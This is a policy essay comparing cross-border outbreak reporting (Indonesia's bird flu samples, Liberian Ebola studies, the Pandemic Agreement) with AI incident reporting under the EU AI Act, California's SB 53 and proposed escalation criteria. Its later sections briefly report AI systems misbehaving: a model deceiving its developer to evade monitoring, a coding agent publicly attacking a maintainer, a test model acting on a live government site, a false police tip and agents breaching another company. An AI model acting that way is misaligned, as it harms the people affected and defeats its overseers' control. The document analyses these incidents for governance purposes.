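When a country reports an outbreak, its laboratories also supply virus samples and genome sequences, which foreign companies and universities turn into vaccines, patents and journal articles. Critics call this extraction. Compensating the country for travel bans would not address this criticism, because it would cover the country's losses without giving it a share of what others gained.

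Some of those gains are ordinary goods, such as vaccine doses. Sending a dose to Berlin instead of Jakarta may be unfair, but it wrongs nobody as a knower, and in her book Fricker treats even unequal access to information as mainly a question of distribution. The complaint is more clearly epistemic when foreign researchers publish a country's findings without its scientists, or never tell its doctors what they found in their patients' blood. A rough test is whether a fair payment would settle the complaint. Enough affordable vaccine would have met Indonesia's main demand in 2007, but Liberian officials would still not have known about research that nobody had sent them, whatever they were paid.

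### Indonesia's bird flu samples

Since 1952, laboratories around the world have sent influenza samples to a WHO network, which uses them to track the virus and recommend strains to vaccine makers. The network had no formal contracts for decades, and problems arose over H5N1, a bird flu that rarely infects people but is often fatal when it does. Rourke (2020), in *Restricting Access to Pathogen Samples and Epidemiological Data*, reports that human infections in Indonesia rose from 19 in 2005 to 55 in 2006, and that about 80% of the 2006 patients died. In almost a fifth of cases, nobody could tell whether the patient had been near sick or dead poultry, so the virus might have been starting to spread between people.

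In December 2006 Indonesia's health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, announced that the country would stop sharing its virus samples until it had fairer access to the vaccines made from them. *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy* (Fidler, 2008) reports that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from a strain that Indonesia gave to WHO. WHO had also acknowledged that patent applicants were claiming modified versions of shared viruses without the consent of the countries that supplied them. Indonesia argued that poorer countries provided the viruses for free and then could not afford the products. It cited the Convention on Biological Diversity, a 1992 treaty that gives states control over the genetic resources in their territory and requires users to get their consent first.

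Indonesia also complained about credit and consent. In guidance from 2005, WHO had promised that its laboratories would ask permission before publishing results from a country's samples or passing the samples outside the network. Indonesian officials said that laboratories had repeatedly broken such guidelines, according to Devex's *Indonesia*. Rourke finds that other countries had withheld samples before 2007, often because they thought foreign scientists were taking credit for their work.

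Unlike the complaint about vaccine prices, this one is epistemic. It isn't testimonial injustice in Fricker's strict sense, since nobody disbelieved Indonesian virologists. Their credibility would suffer later, because scientists whose names are missing from important papers have a weaker publication record.

The United States replied that withholding samples "greatly threatens global public health" and would violate the International Health Regulations. WHO's Director-General, Margaret Chan, took a similar view of the Regulations. Without Indonesia's viruses, WHO could not properly track how H5N1 was changing or keep diagnostic tests up to date. *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic*, a 2007 article, calls the refusal distressing and potentially dangerous but also tries to explain why other developing countries supported it.

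Indonesia had the stronger legal argument on whether the Regulations obliged it to share samples. They did not take effect until June 2007, and they require a country to send WHO "public health information", with a list of examples that does not include samples. Fidler sets out both readings and notes that negotiators dropped a clause from an earlier draft that required samples, but only after a suspected deliberate release. Indonesia's use of the biodiversity treaty is more doubtful. Rourke thinks viruses plainly fall within the treaty's definition of genetic resources, but Fidler objects that the treaty was meant to protect resources that a country had looked after, whereas bird flu had invaded Indonesia and everyone wanted to get rid of it.

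The moral case against Indonesia is stronger than the legal one. A government that withholds a virus gains more leverage as the virus becomes more dangerous, and a missed pandemic strain would probably have killed Indonesians and their neighbours first. Fidler distinguishes between using samples to assess risk and using them to make vaccines, so Indonesia could in principle have kept sharing samples for risk assessment while it bargained over their use in vaccines. But it would have had to trust the network not to pass the viruses to manufacturers, and it was accusing that network of breaking its promises.

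Polite requests had also achieved little. Experts had been warning about poorer countries' access to influenza vaccine since at least 2003, but Indonesia's refusal forced WHO's members to negotiate about it. Hameiri, in *Avian influenza, ‘viral sovereignty’, and the politics of health security in Indonesia*, argues that Supari used the claim of sovereignty in a domestic political struggle. That may be right about her motives, but it wouldn't make the complaint about vaccines any less sound. Indonesia resumed some sharing in September 2007. Luckily, no pandemic had begun there in the meantime.

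### The bargain of 2011

WHO's members settled the dispute, at least on paper, with the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework of 2011. It has two standard contracts, one for transfers between laboratories in WHO's network and another, *SMTA 2*, that binds any company or institute outside the network that receives a sample from it. Under *SMTA 2*, a maker of vaccines or antiviral drugs must choose at least two commitments from a list. It can, for example, donate at least 10% of its vaccine output to WHO during a pandemic, or reserve at least 10% for WHO at affordable prices. WHO can negotiate either figure between 5% and 20%.

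WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation* counts $350 million in contributions and more than 100 of these contracts. Together, the contracts secure about 11% of future pandemic vaccine production, which is much better than what Indonesia had in 2006 but still a modest share. If factories made a billion doses in the first six months of a pandemic, 11% would be 110 million, or about one dose for every fourteen people in Africa. No influenza pandemic has occurred since 2011, so nobody knows whether governments would let manufacturers export the doses while their own citizens were waiting.

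The Framework covers only influenza viruses with pandemic potential. *Navigating the policy landscape*, a review of national rules on sharing pathogens, explains that genetic sequence data do not count as "biological materials" under the Framework. A company that works from a downloaded sequence therefore does not take on the same obligations as one that receives a physical sample.

Rourke's more basic objection is that the Framework, by recognising states' sovereign rights over their biological resources, encouraged governments to hold out for a better deal exactly when a pathogen is most dangerous. She also argues, correctly, that nothing in it would stop a country from doing what Indonesia did. But Indonesia held out before the Framework existed, and could do so simply because it had the samples. For influenza, a country now has somewhat less to gain from holding out, since the companies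 have already made their commitments.

A 2012 dispute over the MERS coronavirus illustrates a drawback of state control. Mohammed Ali Zaki, an Egyptian microbiologist at a hospital in Jeddah, could not work out what was making a patient ill. He sent a specimen to Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, apparently without the Saudi health ministry's consent, and virologists there isolated the new virus. Days after Zaki announced the discovery, he and the Dutch team applied for a patent on the virus's genetic sequence. The Saudi government was furious, and Chan took its side. Zaki got credit for finding the first case, so the government's grievance was about ownership. A strict consent rule would have protected the government's claim, but it might have delayed the discovery.

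### The Liberian antibody studies

In 2015 two Liberian health officials, Bernice Dahn and Vera Mussah, were drafting their country's Ebola recovery plan with Cameron Nutt of the charity Partners in Health when they found a 33-year-old warning. CIDRAP's *1982 study suggested Ebola was in Liberia then* checks their account, published in the *New York Times*, against the original article. Three German researchers had tested blood collected from 433 Liberians in 1978 and 1979 and found Ebola antibodies in 26 of them, or 6%. They wrote that staff in Liberian health centres should be aware that they might see cases and should prepare for the disease to spread inside hospitals. Three more studies, published in 1986, found antibodies in 10.6% to 14% of people sampled in the north-west of the country. As far as Dahn and her co-writers knew, no senior official in the health ministry had heard of any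 of these studies when the epidemic began.

None of the studies had a Liberian co-author, so nobody in the country had a professional reason to remember them. The findings would have been harder to overlook if a Liberian co-author had worked in the ministry. The studies appeared in foreign journals, and even in 2015 a single article could cost $45, about half a week's pay for a Liberian doctor. Few Liberians had the training to continue the research, and it led to no programme to prepare hospitals. The price of the articles probably mattered least, since senior officials at international organisations had not heard of the studies either. Even the Pasteur Institute, which had published the 1982 article, reported in April 2014 that experts had not considered Ebola endemic to the region.

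The warning was also less certain than it looks now. The 1982 article mentions doubts about whether the test reacted only to the right viruses. Formella and Gatherer's *The serology of Ebolavirus* reviews 30 antibody studies and considers scepticism about the early ones justified, but doesn't dismiss them. In one Liberian survey from 1981–82, 11.8% of people tested positive for one species of Ebola but only 1.6% for another, which suggests the test could tell similar viruses apart. Formella and Gatherer's preferred explanation for such results is that a milder, still undiscovered relative of Ebola circulates across much of Africa. If so, the people who tested positive had not necessarily been infected with the virus that killed thousands of Liberians in 2014.

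Even so, Formella and Gatherer conclude that health authorities might have recognised the disease sooner if two of the 1980s papers, on Liberia and Guinea, had been better known. Earlier recognition would have helped most in Guinea, where the epidemic began in late 2013 and spread for months before anyone identified it. Liberia could have used the decades before the epidemic to train nurses and stock gloves, although poor hospitals needed both whether or not anyone had found antibodies.

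In this case, nobody asked Liberians what they knew, so nobody disbelieved them. Fricker borrows a distinction from the philosopher Edward Craig between an informant, who tells us something, and a source of information, such as a tree whose rings we count. Anyone who gives blood for a survey is a source of information, which is wrong only when researchers treat people as nothing more. Advising Liberian health workers in a journal that few of them would ever see comes close to that. Bhakuni and Abimbola's broader account clearly covers this case, since they count it as an epistemic wrong to shut people out from receiving knowledge.

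The epidemic itself produced more complaints of this kind. Foreign agencies and charities ran 22 temporary laboratories in West Africa, and some took patients' samples home when they left. Rourke quotes a doctor from Sierra Leone who accepted that there were genuine reasons for bypassing the usual procedures but felt that foreigners had shown little regard for patients or their countries' sovereignty. The region had too little secure storage for a virus that dangerous, which justified moving the samples but not doing so without telling the governments concerned.

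### Vaccines at the time of Omicron

Laboratories in South Africa and Botswana had just given vaccine makers everywhere the genomes they needed to start testing their products against Omicron. The African research institutes' open letter gave vaccination rates of 66% in Europe and under 24% in South Africa. Many critics saw in this gap the same problem Indonesia had complained about with a different virus.

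However, those percentages measure doses given, not doses available. In the week it reported the variant, South Africa was asking two manufacturers to delay deliveries because its vaccine supply exceeded demand. Rich countries had bought most of the early supply, which helps explain why South Africa's campaign started late, but by November hesitancy was holding it back too. Whatever the mix of causes, vaccines were distributed unequally, and this would have been just as unfair if every European minister had admired South African science. No rule required anyone to correct it. The 2011 Framework did not cover coronaviruses, so it did not require companies that used an Omicron genome to provide doses to southern Africa.

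### The Pandemic Agreement's missing annex

WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, partly to fill that gap. Its Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS) system would cover physical samples and genetic sequences of any pathogen with pandemic potential. Countries would share both quickly and in return get rapid and equitable access to the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

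During a pandemic, participating manufacturers would aim to give WHO access to 20% of their output as they produce it. They would donate at least half of that share, and WHO would get the rest at affordable prices. The 20% target is nearly twice the share WHO has secured through the influenza contracts. The Independent Panel (2025), an expert group set up to review the response to COVID-19, cites the target as a step towards regional self-reliance.

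None of this is in force. Negotiators left the details to an annex, and PAHO notes that countries cannot sign the Agreement until the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO's members, has adopted that annex. The Star's *WHO delays pandemic treaty amid pathogen-sharing dispute* (2026) reported that negotiators did not finish the annex in time for the May 2026 Assembly. They are now aiming for May 2027.

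*WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), written for the advocacy group Third World Network, reports that in September member states were still negotiating what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential, what a country must do when it detects one, and which laboratories and sequence databases should take part. The choice of databases matters a lot. If anyone can download a sequence anonymously, WHO will struggle to show which companies used it and owe something in return. If users have to register and accept terms, some researchers will get the data later or not at all.

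After two more weeks of talks in November, Brazil's ambassador, Tovar da Silva Nunes, reported considerable progress on both access and benefits (News.at, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, 2026). Informal consultations were continuing in Geneva in early December (Patnaik, *A Closer Look*, 2026).

A finished annex would mostly address the distributive complaint. It would have done little for Liberia in 1982, when a blood survey produced a warning but no product, so there was nothing to take a 20% share of.

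### American agreements outside the system

The United States, which has left WHO, is meanwhile negotiating access to specimens with one government at a time. It has signed new health agreements with around two dozen African countries since 2025. *Zambia to sign revised U.S. health deal without patient data* (Zimba, 2026) reports that at least nine of them have agreed to send data and specimens within five days of an American request. The US government may then pass these to as many as ten American organisations, which the agreements do not name. A country that supplied a specimen has no guarantee of receiving any resulting treatment. It would have to pay for the treatment, and the United States would meet its own needs first.

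| Arrangement | What countries supply | What they get | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 Framework | Samples of potentially pandemic influenza | About 11% of pandemic vaccine output, through WHO | In force |
| Pandemic Agreement | Samples and sequences of any potentially pandemic pathogen | Target of 20% of output, through WHO | Annex unfinished |
| US agreements with specimen clauses | Data and specimens within five days of a request | Health aid, and a chance to buy products after American needs | Signed by at least nine countries |

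A health minister with HIV patients to treat could sensibly accept the American terms. The aid pays for treatment now, while a share of pandemic vaccine is useless until there is a pandemic and may not arrive even then. A five-day deadline also helps surveillance.

Countries that refuse these terms risk losing health aid. Zimbabwe turned down its agreement in February 2026, partly over these clauses, and its spokesman said the country would be supplying "raw materials for scientific discovery" with no assurance of access to the products. In September the United States announced that it had ended all health assistance to Zimbabwe. Uganda had accepted American terms on access to health data in December 2025, when refusing would probably have cost it more than a billion dollars in aid. *Digital Colonialism* (Lerner and Barry-Jester, 2026) reports that Frank Ssekamwa, a Ugandan lawyer, described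 the choice as one between exploitation and death. Indonesia had been able to bargain with samples that others urgently needed, but in these negotiations the United States could also threaten to withhold aid.

Governments that refuse such terms do not always lose funding. In October Zambia's health minister announced a revised agreement with no conditions on specimens and no duty to share individual patients' data, and said the United States would still provide $1.5 billion over five years. Other governments may ask for the same terms.

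The specimen clauses could also weaken the PABS system before it starts. If an American company can get a virus sample from an African country through the US government within days, it has less reason to sign a contract with WHO that would commit a fifth of its pandemic output.

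## How AI risks are reported across borders today

A country that confirms a dangerous outbreak must notify WHO, which can then warn other countries. No treaty gives governments a comparable duty to notify each other of dangerous failures in AI systems. It is mostly companies that must report, to regulators in Europe or California. Those regulators largely decide for themselves what to tell other governments.

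### What companies must report

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever the company is based (amended text in Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can do many kinds of task. Under Article 55, providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, or risk a fine. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A serious incident is one that leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights.

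Article 73 separately requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or migration, to report serious incidents, and gives them less time to report the gravest ones. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, count this duty as binding and in force. It may produce few reports for now, because a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. The package has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates for the rules as December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

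The Omnibus also made the AI Office the sole supervisor of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Office will receive serious-incident reports about the systems it supervises. Those reports would previously have gone to national authorities.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice adds more detailed deadlines, but only for companies that choose to sign it. The Code also covers near misses, but the AI Office hears about one only if the company itself judges that the event has seriously undermined its safety case for the model.

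California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers must report the incident to a suitable authority within 24 hours. The law defines frontier models as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Fines can reach $1 million per violation (CalMatters, 2025).

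Most of SB 53's categories of critical safety incident require harm that has already happened, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). Theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, counts only once it leads to a death or injury. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This counts without any injury if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

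SB 53 exempts these reports from California's public records law. State officials may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but the law does not mention foreign governments. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must also produce an anonymised yearly summary, which may be all that foreign ministries see.

Some international arrangements could carry information further. The OECD's common reporting framework, published in 2025, is a voluntary template for describing AI incidents the same way everywhere. After a summit with China in September 2026, the United States announced a channel between the two countries for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call, promising to share alerts about serious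 incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the Paris Call has no deadlines and that neither the United States nor China signed it.

| Arrangement | Who tells whom | Deadline | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the largest general-purpose models tell the AI Office | "Without undue delay" | Binding, in force |
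| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems tell national authorities or the AI Office | Shorter for graver incidents | Binding, but the main high-risk rules start in 2027 and 2028 |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories tell the AI Office | Staged | Voluntary |
| SB 53 | Frontier developers tell California | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | Binding, in force |
| OECD framework | Nobody has to report | None | Voluntary |
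| US–China channel | The two governments tell each other | None known | Announced |
| Paris Call | Signatories alert each other | None | Voluntary |

Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 requires a regulator to pass a report to a government elsewhere, even if most of the harm happened there. A low- or middle-income country therefore has to rely on its own laws or on the goodwill of officials in Brussels and Sacramento.

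### Reporting rules in twenty middle powers

Schwab and colleagues examined those national laws in twenty "AI middle powers", which host no frontier developer but matter as markets or regulators. The sample includes France, Japan, Kenya, Peru and the EU itself. In 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills, they found 27 operative provisions on reporting serious incidents. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions had none of their own. EU law covers two of these, France and Germany. The other eight are Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates.

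A workable reporting duty specifies who gets the report, which events trigger it, when it is due and the consequence of not sending it. Only three of the 27 provisions include both a deadline and a consequence. Two are in the AI Act: Article 73 and the new clause that sends some of its reports to the AI Office. The third is a Brazilian rule that gives courts 72 hours to report harm from their own use of generative AI.

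Only six provisions set a deadline in hours or days, and they are hard to compare because they apply to different events. Guidelines from India's cyber agency, CERT-In, set a six-hour deadline, but only for cyber incidents. If a chatbot began giving dangerous medical advice worldwide after an update, and patients died in Lyon, Pune and Recife, the death in Lyon could require a report to the AI Office. India's short deadline would not apply in Pune because there was no cyber incident, and Brazil's would not apply in Recife because no court was using the chatbot. Anyone comparing official reports would conclude that the harm occurred only in France.

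Six of the twenty jurisdictions are low- or middle-income countries. Brazil, India and Kenya have ten of the 27 provisions between them, while Nigeria, Peru and South Africa have none. South Africa's government withdrew a draft national AI policy in April 2026. Of the ten provisions, only the Brazilian court rule and an Indian rule for online platforms are binding and in force, and neither applies to the company that built the model.

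India is the only jurisdiction in the survey that has deliberately separated reporting from punishment. Its national guidelines describe an AI incident database to which people could report without fear of punishment, and a committee on AI in finance recommended a "tolerant, good-faith approach" to encourage early disclosure. People are less likely to report if they can be punished for what they reveal. A government could protect them from that and still fine those who stay silent, which would encourage reporting.

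India's approach is also mostly a plan. The database isn't running yet, and the finance committee only advises. But platforms can lose legal protection under India's rule for them. Nobody can yet tell whether promising not to penalize people brings in more reports.

Schwab and colleagues read legal texts, so they could miss how the rules work in practice. A Japanese expert told them that companies take a ministry's guidance to mean "obey", although the survey lists no binding AI rules for Japan. They took their definition of a serious incident from the OECD and built much of their framework on the AI Act, which partly explains why the EU comes out best. They left out defence and national security, where governments may share their most sensitive information.

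### What public databases can show

Journalists and volunteers record many AI incidents that no law requires anyone to report. Agarwal and Nene, who work at Indian government institutions, studied two public databases as they stood in May 2024 (*Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, 2025). In the one that records countries, 424 of 905 incidents (46.9%) were from the United States and 21 (2.3%) were from India. In the other, the AI Incident Database, four named contributors had submitted about half of the 657 incidents, and the main sources were American and European news outlets.

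The United States builds and uses a great deal of AI, so it may really have more incidents. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, explain why a simple count can't settle this. The number of recorded incidents depends on three things:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harmful events per use × chance that an event is recorded

A rise in recorded incidents may therefore mean more danger, more users or more press attention. If an Indian incident is one-twentieth as likely to be recorded as an American one, the two countries could have had about the same number of incidents.

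Self-driving cars are an unusually good test because California requires companies to report collisions and the miles their cars drive. Even so, the AI Incident Database had only 75 such incidents from more than ten years, and reports arrived an average of 170 days late. Abraham and colleagues conclude that statistical models alone cannot measure the risk from such data. They propose that panels of experts judge which of six phases a harm has reached, from no known cases, through rapid expansion and two "endemic" phases, to rare and under control. This is a sensible use of poor data, but a panel that reads mainly American and European news could still judge a harm to be rare when it is common in Lagos.

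### A test of eight escalation criteria

Someone also has to decide which incidents other countries need to hear about. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, designed a set of escalation criteria for this, meaning tests that decide whether an incident goes to a higher or international level. An assessor works through eight questions:

1. Did AI help cause the incident?
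2. Does existing law exclude it, for example because it was military?
3. Did a model help someone towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal a model's weights, or did the developer lose control of it?
4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones? If so, the assessor treats them as a group.
5. What kind of harm did it do, and was the harm severe or catastrophic?
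6. Does containing it require countries to work together?
7. Has it done permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. Was it a near miss that exposed a weakness other systems or countries share?

The assessor can mark an incident for escalation, meaning countries should coordinate a response, or for an alert, meaning they should share information or offer help. Otherwise the assessor discards it. A "yes" to the third question leads to escalation at once, even if nobody has been hurt. Gomez and colleagues modelled this on the International Health Regulations, under which a country must notify even a single case of smallpox. They took the idea of grouping incidents from the EU's rules on computer failures at banks.

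They then tried the criteria on ten documented incidents:

| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers used Claude Code for espionage | Escalate |
| Users made sexualised deepfakes with Grok, some of them of minors | Escalate |
| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate |
| Russian military intelligence funded AI-assisted influence campaigns | Escalate |
| A Russian-linked network planted disinformation in AI training data | Escalate |
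| A platform for AI agents left its database exposed | Alert |
| An AI coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert |
| Indian police disrupted an alleged ricin plot | Discard |
| Israel's military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly failed to warn authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |

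The criteria worked best for sudden, severe events in which AI clearly played a part, such as the espionage. But the test is weak evidence that the criteria would catch the right incidents in general. Gomez and colleagues chose the ten cases and applied their own criteria, and they accept that other assessors might reach different decisions. Nobody had independently established which incidents deserved escalation, so the test can't show how often the criteria would miss such incidents or raise false alarms.

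Two of the discarded cases show problems with the first question. The school shooting failed it because AI had not caused the attack. But a company allegedly had a warning and did not pass it on, which a reporting system should prevent.

In the Indian case, nobody had confirmed that the accused used AI, and he already knew some toxicology, so it was reasonable to discard the case. But if a suspect did consult a chatbot, a company abroad might hold the best record of the conversation. An investigator who couldn't get that record would be unable to show that AI was involved, and the case would fail the first question. Police in California could probably get such a record much more easily from a company based there.

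### Why gradual harms drop out

At its peak, Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. OpenAI reported that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, showed possible signs of a mental health emergency. Both cases escalated only because the fourth question let Gomez and colleagues add many small harms together. Existing laws have no such step. SB 53 defines a catastrophe as arising from "a single incident", and the AI Act refers to risks that can spread at scale but contains no instruction to combine related reports.

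Individual psychological cases rarely qualify. A user may become more deluded over months of conversations with a chatbot, but nobody can show whether this would have happened without it. Severity scales make this worse because they are designed around deaths, injuries and money. On Gomez and colleagues' own scale, neither the deepfakes nor the psychological harm reached "severe" in any category, though both scored just below it in several. They seem to have escalated because they judged the total harm to be worse than the scale could show. Another assessor who followed the scale strictly might not have escalated.

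Some harms also have no beginning or end. If any such harm triggers a report, reports will come constantly and officials will ignore them, but if none does, officials will never hear about these harms. Gomez and colleagues propose agreeing on a normal rate and requiring a report when the rate departs from it, as banks do with fraud losses. If the share of affected ChatGPT users rose from 0.07% to 0.1%, more than 200,000 additional people would be affected each week, and that increase would be reportable even though no individual conversation was.

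This would be an improvement, but someone has to choose the normal rate, and only the companies now have the data. A worldwide average can also hide a local change. Suppose 5% of users live in one country and the rate there doubles from 0.07% to 0.14%. The worldwide average rises only to 0.0735%, a change too small to notice. A health ministry would need figures for its own country and languages, and no law in the survey gives it a right to them.

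### Incident reports and scientific assessments

An incident report is a first-hand account of a particular event, and it has to arrive quickly to be useful. A scientific assessment of how serious a kind of risk is takes months and relies mostly on published research. Scientists from poorer countries who help write an assessment gain some influence over which risks people take seriously, but they don't gain access to AI companies' incident reports.

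Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, which more than 100 experts help write. Governments nominate members of its advisory panel. For the first edition, in January 2025, the panel included nominees from Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, as well as from the EU, the OECD and the UN.

The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or affiliation. US and Chinese nationals can therefore hold at most four of the 40 seats, although companies in those two countries build nearly all frontier models. This limit gives other countries much more say than they have over incident reports, but most members will have to rely on what the companies choose to publish.

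### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

One of the most serious AI disclosures of 2026 did not go through any of these public channels. While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI each discovered that some of the encryption used across the internet has mathematical flaws. The AI Act and SB 53 probably did not require either company to report this, because nobody had been harmed and no model had escaped control.

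The companies told the US government first. In a joint statement on 5 December, which Anthropic (2026) published, they wrote that they had reported the weaknesses promptly and consulted officials closely on "what to disclose and when". They did not give the date of that first report.

On 3 December, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that his agency had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that he confirmed the discovery was new and valid but would not name the algorithms, and that he directed journalists to the US National Security Agency (NSA) for questions about who had made it.

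The public had learned of the discovery the day before, when the NSA and two other American agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed findings that affect some cryptography in use. Robinson (2026) points out in *NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office say AI firms disclosed* that the agencies named no company. The three agencies saw no immediate, widespread threat, but in a separate notice that day the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Both assessments could be true if the danger is serious but some years away. Other governments could not check whether it was, because the companies withheld their methods and did not name the algorithms.

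That same week, on 30 November, Anthropic also published a theoretical attack on some newer forms of encryption, which any competent cryptographer could examine. For the withheld discoveries, most governments had to rely on statements from two companies and a few agencies. Britain's confirmation is independent only if its cryptographers checked the mathematics themselves.

Governments could at least assess the warning's advice to switch sooner to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. The American standards for it are public. A government can sensibly follow that advice without fully believing the warning. But switching takes money and skilled staff, and a ministry that doesn't know which algorithms are weak can't tell whether to start with its tax records or its hospitals.

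There is a good case for keeping the methods secret. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to need until the first half of 2027 to finish switching, and publishing an attack before then would help criminals and hostile governments. It is less clear whether they should have named the algorithms. Naming them would help defenders set priorities but also show attackers where to look. The security researcher Christopher Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, argues that officials should brief cryptographers and let them talk, and that NIST, the civilian agency responsible for the standards, should speak for the government instead of the NSA.

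The choice of agency matters to other countries because the NSA breaks their codes as well as protecting America's. European experts already fear depending on American intelligence for this kind of knowledge, according to a Politico report relayed in UNN's *Європу непокоїть можливий контроль США над шифруванням через ШІ* (2026). Governments that are not US intelligence partners have even less information.

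The companies may also have suffered for being open with the government. Soghoian cites a Reuters report that the NSA has since shut down AI cryptography research at the labs and proposed rules for future work. Constantin (2026), in *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute*, relays Axios's comparison of the agency's oversight of unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime". The shutdown may be justified, since the same research could produce new attacks. But if the disclosures led to it, the companies were penalized for reporting because the government believed them.

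## Which lessons carry over from outbreak reporting to AI

Several authors have compared AI incidents with outbreaks. Gomez and colleagues copied the rule that officials must report some hazards before anyone is hurt, and Abraham and colleagues borrowed their phases of harm from disease surveillance. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that China's February 2025 emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. But *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* (The Future Society, 2026) reports that experts at a closed meeting in December 2025 thought AI governance had learned too little from fields such as public health and aviation.

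These comparisons mostly concern how to notice and grade a hazard. The disputes over Omicron and Ebola were about how others treat whoever reports one. Applying their lessons to AI is largely an inference, and a risky one, because a company that reports an AI failure has often caused it.

### Where the comparison holds

AI failures cross borders easily because a model sold in a hundred countries has the same faults in all of them. Neely (2026), in *Pandemic-preparedness analogy for AI governance*, objects that an AI incident is not a pathogen and that "nothing replicates through a population on its own". That is true of a faulty chatbot, which has the same fault everywhere from the day of its release, but it is too strong as a general rule. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, report that University of Toronto researchers showed in June 2026 that AI models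 anyone can download could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads between devices.

Some AI failures are easier to contain than an outbreak. If a company runs a model on its own servers, it can correct the model for every customer at once. It can't do that for a model people have already downloaded.

Early warnings help others in both outbreak reporting and AI. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* describes several recent incidents, including one in 2026 in which OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Matias and Zhang report that after a badly contained OpenAI security test in the summer of 2026, developers quickly found that similar incidents had happened at other firms without being discovered or disclosed.

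Disclosure can also harm AI developers through damaged reputations, legal liability and closer attention from regulators, according to The Future Society, but the evidence is thinner than it is for outbreaks. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live US government website instead of filling in a practice form. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the White House's AI task force then said developers must disclose such incidents immediately. After another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, the police complained about how long Anthropic had taken to detect and report it. Neither consequence is comparable to Peru's loss of hundreds of millions of dollars in trade.

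### Where the comparison breaks down

When those who disclose a hazard also control it, the losses they suffer as a result are not always unfair or harmful. Punishing South Africa for reporting Omicron could not have made the variant less likely to arise, because the country did not create it. But an AI developer may test its model more carefully if it could face a penalty. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite a study of American laws that require companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general. The laws reduced complaints of identity theft by about 10%, possibly because companies became more careful.

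Outbreaks and AI incidents also differ in who holds the evidence. A country with an outbreak has the patients and the samples, which gave Indonesia something to bargain with in 2007. For most AI incidents, only developers can see the early signs of danger, and Gomez and colleagues argue that developers have the least incentive to report them. People who could judge the harm cannot see what caused it. The Future Society adds that confidentiality clauses usually stop developers and the businesses that use their models from seeing each other's data, so each can plausibly blame the other.

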